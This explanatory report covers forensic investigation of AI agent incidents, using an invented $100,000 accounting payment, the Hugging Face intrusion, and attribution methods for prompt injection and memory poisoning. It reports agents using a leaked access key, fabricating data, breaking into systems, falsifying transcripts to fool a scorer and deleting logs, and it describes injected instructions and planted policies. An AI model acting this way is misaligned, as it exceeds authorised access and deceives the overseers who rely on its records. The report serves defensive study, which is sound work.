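Even without an attacker, the investigator has to find out what needs repair. Suppose the accounting service's mailbox had contained nothing hostile, but the agent had still made a $100,000 payment that nobody wanted.

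The agent may have learned a flawed goal. If its training rewarded finishing tasks more than honesty, the agent might invent an account number when an invoice lacks one. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an OpenAI research model that could not obtain some county earnings data. It tried a leaked access key, failed again, and then supplied nine values that it claimed to have copied from a chart. Only the developer can correct a fault like this through training.

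Even a better-behaved model could cause the same loss if its instructions were vague. An employee might tell the agent to clear all outstanding bills, forgetting that the client disputes one of them. A clearer instruction would help, but the service should not depend on getting one. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped in 90% of re-runs if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

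The test set-up could also be at fault. The service's staff might test a new version of the agent on what they think is a copy of the accounts and tell it that all payments are simulated. If the payment tool is still connected to the bank, the agent has a false description of its situation, as Claude did.

In each of these cases, the agent could make the payment only because it also had permission to send $100,000 without an employee's approval. The service controls that permission, even when the original fault is the developer's. Lemieux and Abouzeid similarly assign responsibility for prevention according to who controls the agent, its surroundings and its targets, but they separate this from blame and legal liability. A list of approved recipients would not have stopped payment of the disputed bill or a test payment to one of the client's regular suppliers, so the service would also have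 needed an employee to check large payments.

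## What evidence survives an incident

The accounting service's client may not notice the missing $100,000 for weeks, and by then some of the best evidence will be gone. Computer investigators traditionally collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have adapted that practice to AI systems in a list of nine kinds of evidence, which is applied here to the accounting case.

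| Evidence, most short-lived first | What it could show about the payment | How to preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the chips running the model | The model's internal state when it chose to pay | Set up special recording in advance; rarely practical today |
| The assembled context | Everything the model had in front of it, including hidden text | Save each request to the model as the harness sends it |
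| Network traffic and tool calls in transit | What the agent actually sent to the bank | Capture the traffic as it passes |
| Memory of the server running the harness | Unfinished steps and temporary settings | Copy it before anyone restarts the server |
| Logs of requests and responses | When each step happened and which model handled it | Turn logging on beforehand; stop automatic deletion |
| The document store the agent searches | Whether it held a planted document | Make a dated copy of the whole store |
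| Saved traces and the agent's notes | Which tools the agent used; whether its notes held the stranger's account number | Copy them before cleaning the notes |
| The model's weights | Whether someone altered the model | The developer keeps a signed copy of each version |
| Training data and records | Whether a fault or backdoor came from training | The developer keeps the data and a record of its origin |

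The investigator also computes a hash of each copied file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) and records who has handled the copy. They also need a dated copy of the agent's configuration, including its standing instructions and payment permissions, because the service will probably change it straight after the incident.

The evidence near the top of the table usually exists only if someone set up recording before the incident. The weights and training data last much longer, but the developer holds them, so the business that first suffers the harm often cannot get the evidence that would best explain it.

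Logs can also disappear quickly. The security blogger Fortuna writes in *When the AI lies to its own logs* that in many deployments the relevant data expires within seven to thirty days, while lawyers are still working out what they need. In the earlier example of a March email that led to a June payment, the agent's note might be the only remaining sign of the attack. An employee who deleted the note to make the agent safe would destroy that evidence.

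### Three levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. The developer has white-box access because it holds the weights and training data. The deployer has grey-box access because it holds the logs, prompts, document stores and traces. An outsider has black-box access and sees only inputs and outputs. In practice, investigators often have a mixture, such as logs without the standing instructions.

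In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case of the financial firm whose assistant promotes a fraudulent product, three investigators reach conclusions of different strength. The model's provider links the behaviour to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, the extra training material that adapts a model to a particular job. The firm shows that the suspicious entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that its transaction checks ran as configured. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate the provider's finding as high confidence and the firm's as medium confidence.

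The regulator has to study a substitute model built to imitate the assistant. The regulator can show that the harmful advice was systematic, but not whether the model itself or something it had read caused it. The provider has also updated the model since the incident, so the regulator cannot test the original. Its conclusion gets a low rating.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose both the cause and the ratings, and they have not tested their procedure on a set of real investigations. They also warn that methods for linking behaviour to training examples are approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce, so even the provider's finding is not proof. The firm's finding is also incomplete, because a check can run exactly as configured and still be too weak.

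The accounting service's client starts with little more than a bank statement, but that may be enough to begin a claim. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), law professor Anat Lior argues that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. A $100,000 payment to a stranger might support a similar inference, but it would not show whether the service, the developer or the connector's supplier was at fault.

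### What researchers recovered from OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and control through messaging apps. It can send email, browse the web and run commands. For *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, gave it a series of tasks and copied the disk after each one. They compared successive copies to see which files each task had changed.

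The session transcripts held the richest evidence. They contained the user's messages, the model's replies, every tool call with its inputs and result, and any reasoning the model's provider had supplied. When a user deleted a session, OpenClaw only renamed the transcript, so the researchers could still read it. They also found the agent's notes, files users had sent, records of scheduled tasks, and earlier versions of the settings.

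OpenClaw keeps runtime logs separate from the transcript. If a tool call appears in the logs but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. But when OpenClaw starts up, it deletes log files more than 24 hours old, so an owner who restarts it to try to fix it may erase the logs needed to check the transcript.

Gruber and Hilgert trace each action back through the transcript to a user's message, a note, a scheduled task or the model's earlier reasoning. They then place it in one of four classes:

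- The user directly instructed the action.
- The agent inferred it from an ambiguous instruction.
- The agent initiated it.
- The evidence does not settle the question.

A payment would belong in the first class if the user told the agent to pay that particular invoice, and might belong in the second if the user told it to "clear outstanding bills". A payment that followed a hidden instruction in an email fits none of the classes well. The user did not ask for it, but calling it agent-initiated would leave out the attacker. The investigator has to record whose text prompted the action as well as how closely the action matched the user's request.

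The labels in a transcript can also mislead. When an OpenClaw agent passes part of its work to a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the agent's instructions as a user's message. An investigator who read only that transcript might think a person had given the instructions.

Gruber and Hilgert could not recover the exact context, because OpenClaw does not save the full text it sends to the model. A summary stored with the session may list the available tools, but it leaves out their full descriptions, where an attacker would put the instructions in a poisoned tool. The transcript shows the agent's changes to its own notes, but not changes that a person or another program made directly to the files.

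The study examined the disk of one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and other agents may leave much less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results with an earlier study of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents. That study recovered no structured record of tool calls, partly because AutoGen had dropped its runtime logging and partly because the researchers had not looked for one.

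### Re-runs and model updates

Even with complete records, an investigator may not be able to reproduce what the agent did. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of regular chores instead. Runs can differ because a model's output is partly random, and because the context may change slightly or outside services may return different answers. A single re-run therefore shows only one of the things the agent might have done. The settings files and folder layout stayed the same across runs, so an investigator can treat those much like ordinary computer evidence.

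A provider can also change the model without telling its customers, so a re-run may test a different model from the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that links an output to the exact model version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. For now, a deployer can save the version name the provider reports, but usually has no way to check it.

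Sometimes the original model is unavailable. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model responsible for most of the intrusion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that its investigators could not query that model. They could read what the model had written, but could not test how it would have acted in slightly different circumstances.

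### Logs the agent can change, and reasoning that may mislead

Fortuna warns that an agent with permission to write to its own logs can follow an injected instruction to falsify them. OpenClaw stores its transcripts in the user's home folder, where an agent with broad file access could probably edit them.

METR found false entries in records of the Hugging Face incident, although no attacker had asked for them. Some agents had discovered how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained altered tool records. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer of their test. Every case METR found was a small and obvious trial, and the transcripts still showed the steps the agents took to set up the deception. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler changes.

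Some agents tried to delete logs stored inside their own test environment, but METR saw no sign that this had changed the transcripts it received from OpenAI. To guard against deletion, a deployer should send a copy of each log entry to a system the agent cannot write to. An investigator can also compare the agent's trace with records that other companies keep. In the accounting case, the bank's record would show the amount and the recipient regardless of what the agent's log contained.

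The model's written reasoning is harder to check, because no outside record of it exists. Gruber and Hilgert found that providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini supply only summaries, sometimes with an encrypted version of the reasoning that investigators cannot read. They also cite experiments in which models did not mention hints that had changed their answers. Even if the reason given in a summary is that the invoice was due, the hidden instruction may have caused the agent to pay.

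Reasoning can still be valuable evidence, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends using it to help identify causes. METR, which had access to the full reasoning and not just summaries, found that agents trying to falsify the record of their actions often discussed the plan openly in their reasoning. It saw little interest in disguising the reasoning itself. An explicit plan to deceive is probably better evidence than an innocent explanation, but the investigator should check either against what the agent did.

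### Evidence held by another company

Hugging Face had its own logs of the intrusion but at first had trouble analysing them. Commercial AI tools refused to process the attacker's code because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The company instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own servers.

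OpenAI held the agents' traces. In July 2026 Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish them so that researchers could study what had happened. Delangue had not sued, and no regulator had ordered disclosure, so OpenAI was free to refuse. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works elsewhere, also called for a detailed transcript. Schulman wanted to find out whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking, and Hugging Face's logs could not show that.

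In August OpenAI published its own technical report. It also let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine transcripts on its premises for six days, spread over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and could redact non-public information. METR reports that, apart from marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledges taking care not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

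Because the transcripts were so long, METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the intrusion. METR noticed no deliberate deception, but found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. METR therefore warns that some of the summaries may be too charitable.

An accounting client has much less influence over a large developer than Hugging Face does. The client's first step would be to ask the service, the developer and the connector's supplier to stop deleting relevant records. More than a dozen US state attorneys general have made such a request to OpenAI, according to Axios. A request can preserve evidence, but to see it the client would normally need the holder's cooperation or a court order, which EU product-liability law makes available in some cases. According to The Next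 Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Delangue wants the law to go further and require companies to publish agents' traces.

### Record-keeping and reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already requires some companies to report incidents and will later require some to keep logs. Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the Act, a system's "provider" is the company responsible for developing it.

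The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the high-risk rules in July 2026. The postponed rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 to regulated products. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the amended timetable for the whole Act.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic recording of events (Article 12) | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
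| Keep technical documentation and logs (Articles 18 and 19) | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | August 2026 |
| Track, document and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 |

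The Omnibus did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73, which Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists as in force since August 2, 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear whether the duty covers any system yet. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) puts the reporting deadlines at two to fifteen days, depending on the incident. OpenClaw could delete its runtime logs before even the two-day deadline.

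Paying invoices is not among the Act's listed high-risk uses, so the Act probably would not require the accounting service's agent to keep logs. Even high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The service would have to keep records for its own protection or because its contracts required them.

Article 55 puts the duty on the developer once it places a model on the market. The Next Web points out that OpenAI never did this with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but the incident would also have to count as serious. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights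 law, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI considers only the last of these a plausible fit for the Hugging Face case.

California, New York and Illinois also require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but LawAI finds it far from clear that the Hugging Face breach triggered those laws.

The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the EU body that supervises certain AI systems, to order a company under its supervision to keep any data needed to check compliance with the Act. The Office may use the data it collects only to enforce the Act, so it could not pass the records to an injured client for a damages claim. But the order would stop the company from deleting the records before the client could ask a court for access.

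## Tracing an action back to the text that caused it

Suppose the accounting service did save all the text its agent was working from when it sent the $100,000. That could be tens of thousands of words of emails, invoices, notes and tool results. The trace shows that the agent read an email and then called the payment tool, but not which text supplied the account number. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence in agents, describes a similar gap. A simple log may show that an agent opened a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

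Context attribution methods score each part of the context by its influence on the model's output. They work within a single session, so they can point to a note from an earlier session but cannot show how it got there.

### Scoring a text by adding or removing it

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem formally. A model receives an instruction and a context and produces an output O, here the request to pay the stranger. The investigator splits the context into n segments, T₁ to Tₙ, which can be sentences, paragraphs or blocks of 100 words. The investigator then chooses a number K and tries to find the K segments that contribute most to O.

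A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Anyone who can see those probabilities can work out how likely the model is to produce O from a given selection of segments. Let v(S) be that probability when the context contains only the segments in S. An investigator can then score a segment in several ways:

- **Alone:** v(Tᵢ), the probability of O when Tᵢ is the whole context.
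- **Leave-one-out:** v(all segments) − v(all segments except Tᵢ).
- **Shapley value:** the average increase in v from adding Tᵢ to the segments already present, over every possible order of adding them.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Its formula is

φ(Tᵢ) = Σ [r! (n − r − 1)! / n!] × [v(R with Tᵢ) − v(R)]

The sum runs over every set R of the other segments, and r is the number of segments in R. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the segments in R come before Tᵢ.

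An invented example shows why the choice of score matters. An agent's context has five segments. Two texts in it direct money to a stranger's account: a hidden instruction in an invoice and a note that an attacker planted in March. The agent pays the stranger with probability 0.90 if the context contains at least one of these texts and the client's genuine email approving this week's bills. Otherwise the probability is zero.

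| Segment (all scores invented) | Alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's genuine email approving the bills | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Hidden instruction in the invoice | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Note planted in March | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| A supplier's newsletter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A message about office hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No segment causes the payment by itself, so each scores zero when tested alone. Leave-one-out also gives both hostile texts a zero, because removing either one leaves the other, which still names the account. Shapley values are positive for all three relevant texts, but the honest email's value is four times that of either hostile text.

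### Searching a long context

An exact Shapley calculation needs the probability of O for every possible selection of segments. Five segments have 32 selections, but 200 segments have more than any computer could try. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which segments can be added. Even with 20 orders, the estimate took Wang and colleagues more than an hour per output on their longest documents.

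TracLLM saves time by searching in groups. It halves the context repeatedly until there are more than K groups, scores each group as if it were one segment, and keeps only the K highest-scoring groups. It then halves those groups and repeats the scoring and selection until each remaining group contains a single segment.

TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of the increases each text produces, because a text needed to complete a chain of reasoning has little effect when it is added before the rest of the chain. It also runs the search with each of the three kinds of score and gives each text the highest of its three results.

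The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and three sets of documents averaging about 10,600 to 18,400 words. The researchers inserted a malicious instruction at five random places in each document and asked each method for the five most influential 100-word segments. TracLLM's precision, the share of returned segments that were malicious, was 0.94 to 0.98. Its recall, the share of malicious segments that it returned, was 0.77 to 0.84. Leave-one-out had a precision of 0.21 at best, because when it removed one copy of the instruction, the other four still had their effect.

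Scoring each segment alone did almost exactly as well as TracLLM on this test, and took about five seconds instead of six minutes or more. TracLLM's longer search was worthwhile when two texts produced the output only together. In one such test on GPT-4o-mini, it found 95% of the malicious texts, while scoring each segment alone found 14%.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, with exact Shapley values and a large enough K, the search finds every responsible text if the output requires all of those texts together or if any one of them is enough. The invented example meets neither condition, because the payment requires the client's email and one of two other texts. If the client's email and the hidden instruction were in the same group, that group could produce the payment by itself. The March note would then score zero, and the search could discard it.

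The same research group later developed a faster method, *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which uses attention weights. These are numbers inside the model that determine how much each earlier token affects the processing of a later one. AttnTrace runs the context and the output through the model together and measures the attention weights between the output's tokens and each segment of the context.

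A simple average of these weights works poorly. Most tokens in a segment carry little useful information, and when several texts call for the same output, the attention is spread among them. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five tokens in each segment that receive the most attention. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the segments, so that a hostile text often appears without all its duplicates. The final score is

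score(Tᵢ) = (1/30) × Σ e(Tᵢ, selection b)

where e is the five-token average for Tᵢ in selection b, or zero if that selection leaves Tᵢ out.

On the same documents, AttnTrace had a precision of 0.96 to 0.99 and a recall of 0.78 to 0.85, and took less than 45 seconds per output. Its developers also tested it on an 18,350-word research paper containing a concealed request for a positive review. GPT-4o-mini had reviewed the paper and strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace ranked the segment with the request first. This task is similar to finding a hidden instruction in an invoice.

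These tests mostly involved answering questions about documents. The test closest to the accounting case used an agent that works with health records. The agent retrieved 50 entries from memory, three of which were poisoned. TracLLM found at least 98% of the poisoned entries in each of five versions of the attack. Removing the texts it identified reduced the attacks' success rate from 74–93% to at most 7%.

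### Looking for the injected text itself

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, search for text that looks injected, without using the agent's model or its output. Their method has three steps:

1. It splits each sentence wherever two neighbouring words differ enough in meaning, according to a language model's numerical representation of each word.
2. It uses a detector, a model trained to recognise injected instructions, to find the first segment at which the text so far looks contaminated. It sets that segment aside and repeats the search until the remaining text passes.
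3. It looks for data that belongs to the injected instruction, such as an account number after an order to pay.

The third step is necessary because a bare account number does not look like an instruction. PromptLocate checks whether the suspect text fits what comes after it, using a contextual inconsistency score:

CIS = log P(later text, given the task and earlier clean text) − log P(later text, given the same material plus the suspect text)

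A positive score means the suspect text makes the later text less likely, which suggests the suspect text does not belong there. PromptLocate marks the shortest stretch with a positive score, if the detector accepts what remains.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. On banking tasks, precision was 0.98 and recall 0.96, and removing the marked text reduced the attacks' success score from 0.65 to zero. On tasks in the messaging service Slack, recall was only 0.73, but the success score still fell from 0.92 to 0.05.

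PromptLocate does much worse on long contexts. In a test reported in the AttnTrace paper, it marked an average of 1,173 tokens, of which about 1,093 were clean. The paper suggests that this happened because the detector had not been trained on long texts. An investigator could use attribution first to narrow the search. In another test, a similar detector raised a false alarm on every clean long context. When it examined only the three segments that AttnTrace ranked highest, the false-alarm rate fell to 6%, but the detector then missed up to 21% of successful attacks.

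Because PromptLocate does not look at the agent's output, it could also mark a hidden instruction that the agent had ignored.

### From the decisive step to the decisive sentence

An agent's trace also has an order, which Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, use to find the moment when the final action became likely. Their method reveals the trace to the model one step at a time. The gain at step i is

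gain(i) = log p(action, given steps 1 to i) − log p(action, given steps 1 to i−1)

A large gain marks a step that made the action much more likely. The method then scores each sentence in that step by adding two quantities:

- **Drop** = log p(action, given the context) − log p(action, given the context without the sentence)
- **Hold** = log p(action, given only the sentence) − log p(action, given the context)

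The context here includes everything up to and including the decisive step. A high Drop suggests the action depended on the sentence, and a high Hold suggests the sentence was enough by itself to produce it.

The researchers built eight traces using Llama-3.1-70B. In one, a user asked a personal assistant to read an email, and an instruction in the email made the assistant send private address data to an outsider. The method identified the step that returned the email, and then the injected instruction itself. Across all the cases, about 94% of the time the top-ranked sentence was one that all five human annotators had chosen, compared with 81% for leave-one-out. Eight traces are a small sample, and the annotators judged which sentences had probably mattered, so agreement with them does not prove that the method found the true cause.

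The result can also depend on the order in which the agent reads the texts. If the agent in the invented example reads the March note, then the client's email and finally the invoice, the client's email gets the entire gain. The payment is already likely by the time the agent reads the hidden instruction, so that instruction gets none.

### Explaining a single tool call

Outside text often has a legitimate influence on a tool call, since an agent cannot pay an invoice without reading it. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, therefore try to separate text that supplies facts from text that gives orders. They define the "control effect" of outside text on a tool call as

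control effect = log p(call, given the full context) − log p(call, given a context in which outside text can inform but not steer)

Nobody can construct that second context perfectly, and the probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison. Before a tool call goes ahead, a language model rewrites the outside text. It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences and direct orders into third-person statements, and it weakens claims that an action is necessary. The agent then chooses its next step again from the rewritten context, with its earlier actions held fixed so that unrelated differences cannot build up between the two runs.

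If the agent makes the same call again, AttriGuard allows it. If the agent uses the same tool with different details, another model checks whether the original call fits the user's task. If the agent no longer uses the tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. He et al. designed AttriGuard as a live defence, but an investigator with the saved context could make the same comparison afterwards.

In tests on four models, no standard attack succeeded. The tests excluded cases in which the user lets the action depend entirely on text that an attacker can change, as when a user asks an agent to complete every task in a shared file. An instruction to pay incoming invoices as written would come close to this.

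### What a deployer can run, and what an attacker can evade

| Method | What it needs from the agent's model | Reported time or cost | Test against attackers who adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | Output probabilities or, in a variant, only the text of its outputs | 6 to 11 minutes on long documents | None |
| AttnTrace | Attention weights, or those of a stand-in model | 19 to 44 seconds on long documents | Found every successful hostile text in a small test |
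| PromptLocate | Nothing | 6 to 11 seconds on average | Overlap with the true injected text of 0.86 to 0.96 across eight attacks |
| Step and sentence scores (Qian and colleagues) | Output probabilities | Not reported | None |
| AttriGuard | Ordinary queries | About twice as many tokens | 6.6% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash |

A deployer that rents a closed model cannot see its attention weights and may not see full output probabilities. A variant of TracLLM avoids this problem by comparing the wording of the model's outputs. AttnTrace can analyse another model's output by using an open model as a stand-in. With Llama-3.1-8B standing in for GPT-5, it found 92% of the malicious segments in one test, and removing the segments it returned reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to zero.

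A stand-in model's attention weights show which texts influence the stand-in, but GPT-5 may have relied on something else. If a deployer used such a result against the developer, the developer could object on these grounds. Only the developer could settle this, by running the method on GPT-5 itself.

An attacker who expects an investigation may try to make the hostile text harder to trace. AttnTrace reports two tests of this. The first optimised hostile texts to produce a chosen answer while attracting little attention from the model, but found none that both worked and escaped detection. It used one small model and a single hostile text per context. The second test split an instruction into four pieces scattered through the context. The method's recall was 0.77 to 0.87 when it returned five segments. Returning ten raised recall to at least 0.88, but more than half of the returned segments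 were innocent.

Asking a model to name its own sources is much easier to defeat. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o cite the texts behind an answer. On one dataset, precision fell from 0.88 to 0.50 when the poisoned texts included a request not to cite them.

### What a high score does not show

A high score means that a text influenced the output, but the text may not be part of an attack. In one trace that Qian and colleagues built, which involved no attacker, a financial assistant instructed to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The most influential step was the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself.

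*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such scores separate authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a tool. The tool's answer has to influence the payment, but the user has still authorised the payment. The researchers built 24 matched cases in which the authorised action stayed the same and only the source of one necessary detail changed, from the user's request to a legitimate tool.

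They first used a score modelled on CausalArmor, a defence that compares how strongly the user's request and outside text each support an action. The code was not available, so they rebuilt the score from its published description. With both scoring models, moving the detail to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases. On average, this harmless change shifted the score more than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. A cutoff that avoided every false alarm missed 75% of unauthorised actions with one model and 62.5% with the other.

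Two more elaborate defences also had trouble telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones. AgentWatcher applies written rules to the most influential text. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and only 4 of 24 authorised ones, but when the outside text contradicted the user, it flagged every action. AttriGuard blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

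In a live test of 14 tasks, AttriGuard still reduced the unauthorised outcome from 24% to 3% of runs in which outside text contradicted the user. It can therefore be a useful defence, even though a blocked call is weak evidence that the user had not authorised the action. In the accounting case, the investigator would have to compare the payment with what the employees had requested and the client had approved.

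An influence score also does not show who wrote a text. The hidden instruction would receive the same score whether a stranger emailed it or the email connector inserted it, so the investigator would still have to check the original email.

A high score also doesn't show that the agent would otherwise have behaved well. The scores measure the probability of one specific output, here a payment to the stranger's account. Removing the hidden instruction might reduce that probability to zero, but the agent might still invent another account number and send the money there. TracLLM and AttnTrace also return their K highest-ranked segments even when no text in the context caused the output. Wang and colleagues suggest checking how likely the model is to produce the same output without any context. A high probability would suggest that the model itself is part of the cause.

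## Telling an attack from a fault in the model

Context attribution can show which text influenced the payment. Investigators have to run the agent again without that text to find out whether it would have paid a stranger anyway.

### A planted policy in shared memory

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, studied an attack that leaves very little suspicious evidence in the logs. They built a system of three agents that produce business reports. One looks up company policies, another summarises them, and the last writes the report. All three search the same document store, which began with 90 ordinary documents and saves the agents' outputs after each session.

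The attacker in this study can upload a document but cannot change the model, its standing instructions or the users' requests. The document reads like a compliance policy and requires reports to include an identifier, such as a customer or patient number, that privacy rules bar from those reports. The agents find the document when they look up policies and treat it as genuine. It contains no order to ignore earlier instructions, which filters usually catch.

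The researchers tested 70 such documents, 50 for finance and 20 for health records. They ran the agents with and without each document on five small open models: gpt-oss-20b, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-7B. With gpt-oss-20b, the main model, 65 of the documents increased disclosure and the other five made no difference. On average, the 65 documents raised the share of agents that disclosed an identifier by 69 percentage points with gpt-oss-20b and by 51 to 64 points with the other models.

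Two of the four safety filters, including one trained to detect memory poisoning, flagged nothing. The other two flagged 20% and 30% of the finished reports. But in 59 of the 65 cases, gpt-oss-20b cited the planted document in its reasoning as its authority for the disclosure, so an investigator who read the reasoning and asked who had issued that policy might have found the attack.

### What automated log readers concluded

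Ahad and colleagues then took the logs of 64 cases in which the planted document had caused the harm and gave them to three automated methods for diagnosing agent failures. Each method uses a language model to read the log, without running the agents again. The methods come from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which also introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

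| How the language model reads the log | Its verdicts on the 64 cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 32 blamed memory, 32 blamed the model | 50% |
| By repeatedly choosing the half that contains the mistake | 64 blamed the model | 0% |
| One step at a time | 64 called the cause ambiguous | 0% |

Only one of the attribution system's methods confidently blamed the model in all 64 failures, although the paper's abstract describes the whole system as doing so. The method that read the whole log at once did no better than a coin toss, and the one that read it step by step produced no diagnosis. Ahad and colleagues argue that an organisation with an ambiguous verdict will retrain the model by default and leave the planted document in place. But a careful investigator could equally treat that verdict as a reason to search the document store.

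The researchers compare these results with 53.5%, the best accuracy that Zhang and colleagues achieved on ordinary failures. A method with that accuracy would almost never get all 64 cases wrong. But the 53.5% measures how often a method named the right agent among several, where random guessing scores 12% to 29%, and telling an attack from a fault in the model is a different task. The comparison therefore cannot show that planted documents are harder to diagnose than ordinary failures, although getting all 64 wrong is still a poor result.

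Finding the exact step at which a run went wrong is harder still. The best method in the original Who&When study found the right step 14.2% of the time. Newer models do better. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, reading one step at a time, found the right step 32% of the time for the dataset's automatically generated systems and 17% of the time for its handcrafted ones. Even the correct answers are partly a matter of judgement, as the three experts who labelled the dataset spent 84 hours on it and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

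### What the indistinguishability theorem proves

Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that nobody can tell such an attack from a faulty model by auditing the model. According to their theorem, for any series of session logs from agents with a poisoned memory, a misaligned model with a clean memory could have produced an identical series. A misaligned model here is one whose training has left it inclined to make the disclosures. The proof runs as follows:

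1. Take the logs of the poisoned system.
2. Build a second system in which harmless filler replaces the planted document without changing the search rankings.
3. Train the second system's model to disclose the identifier as often as the first system does.
4. The outputs and the filters' verdicts now match, so an auditor who relies on them cannot tell which system produced which log.

The proof supports a narrower conclusion than the one the researchers draw. They conclude that no audit of the model, including red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour), can separate the two causes. But the paper defines the logs to include the documents that the agents retrieved, and the planted policy and the filler are different texts. The logs therefore match only for an auditor who cannot tell a planted policy from a genuine one, and the auditor might be able to find out by calling the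 compliance department.

Red-teaming the models with a clean memory would also distinguish the two systems, because only the second system's model would still make the extra disclosures. The researchers used the same comparison to show that their documents had caused the disclosures.

The theorem is still a reason for caution when an auditor sees only session logs and has to accept the retrieved policies without checking them. An outside regulator might be in that position, but the accounting service can rerun its agent.

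### The removal test

Ahad and colleagues developed a removal test for this purpose, which they call Counterfactual Composition Testing. It works through the document store in five steps:

1. Run the agents three times with the full store. If the violation occurs in fewer than two runs, stop, because there is no stable harm to explain.
2. Rank the documents by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the top document and run the agents three more times.
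4. If the violation now occurs in fewer than two runs, name that document as the cause.
5. Otherwise, put the document back and try the next one. If none remains, report that the test found no cause.

The test takes six runs if the planted document is ranked first and 276 if it is ranked last in a store of 91 documents. Each run involves all three agents. The ranking usually saves time, because an attacker wants the agents to retrieve the document often.

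The researchers tried the method on 25 attacks and 14 benign cases. In one attack, the violation did not recur in the first step, so there was nothing to diagnose. The method found the planted document in 21 of the other 24 attacks and raised no false alarms in the benign cases. Another method, which inspects the documents' content, found none of the planted documents.

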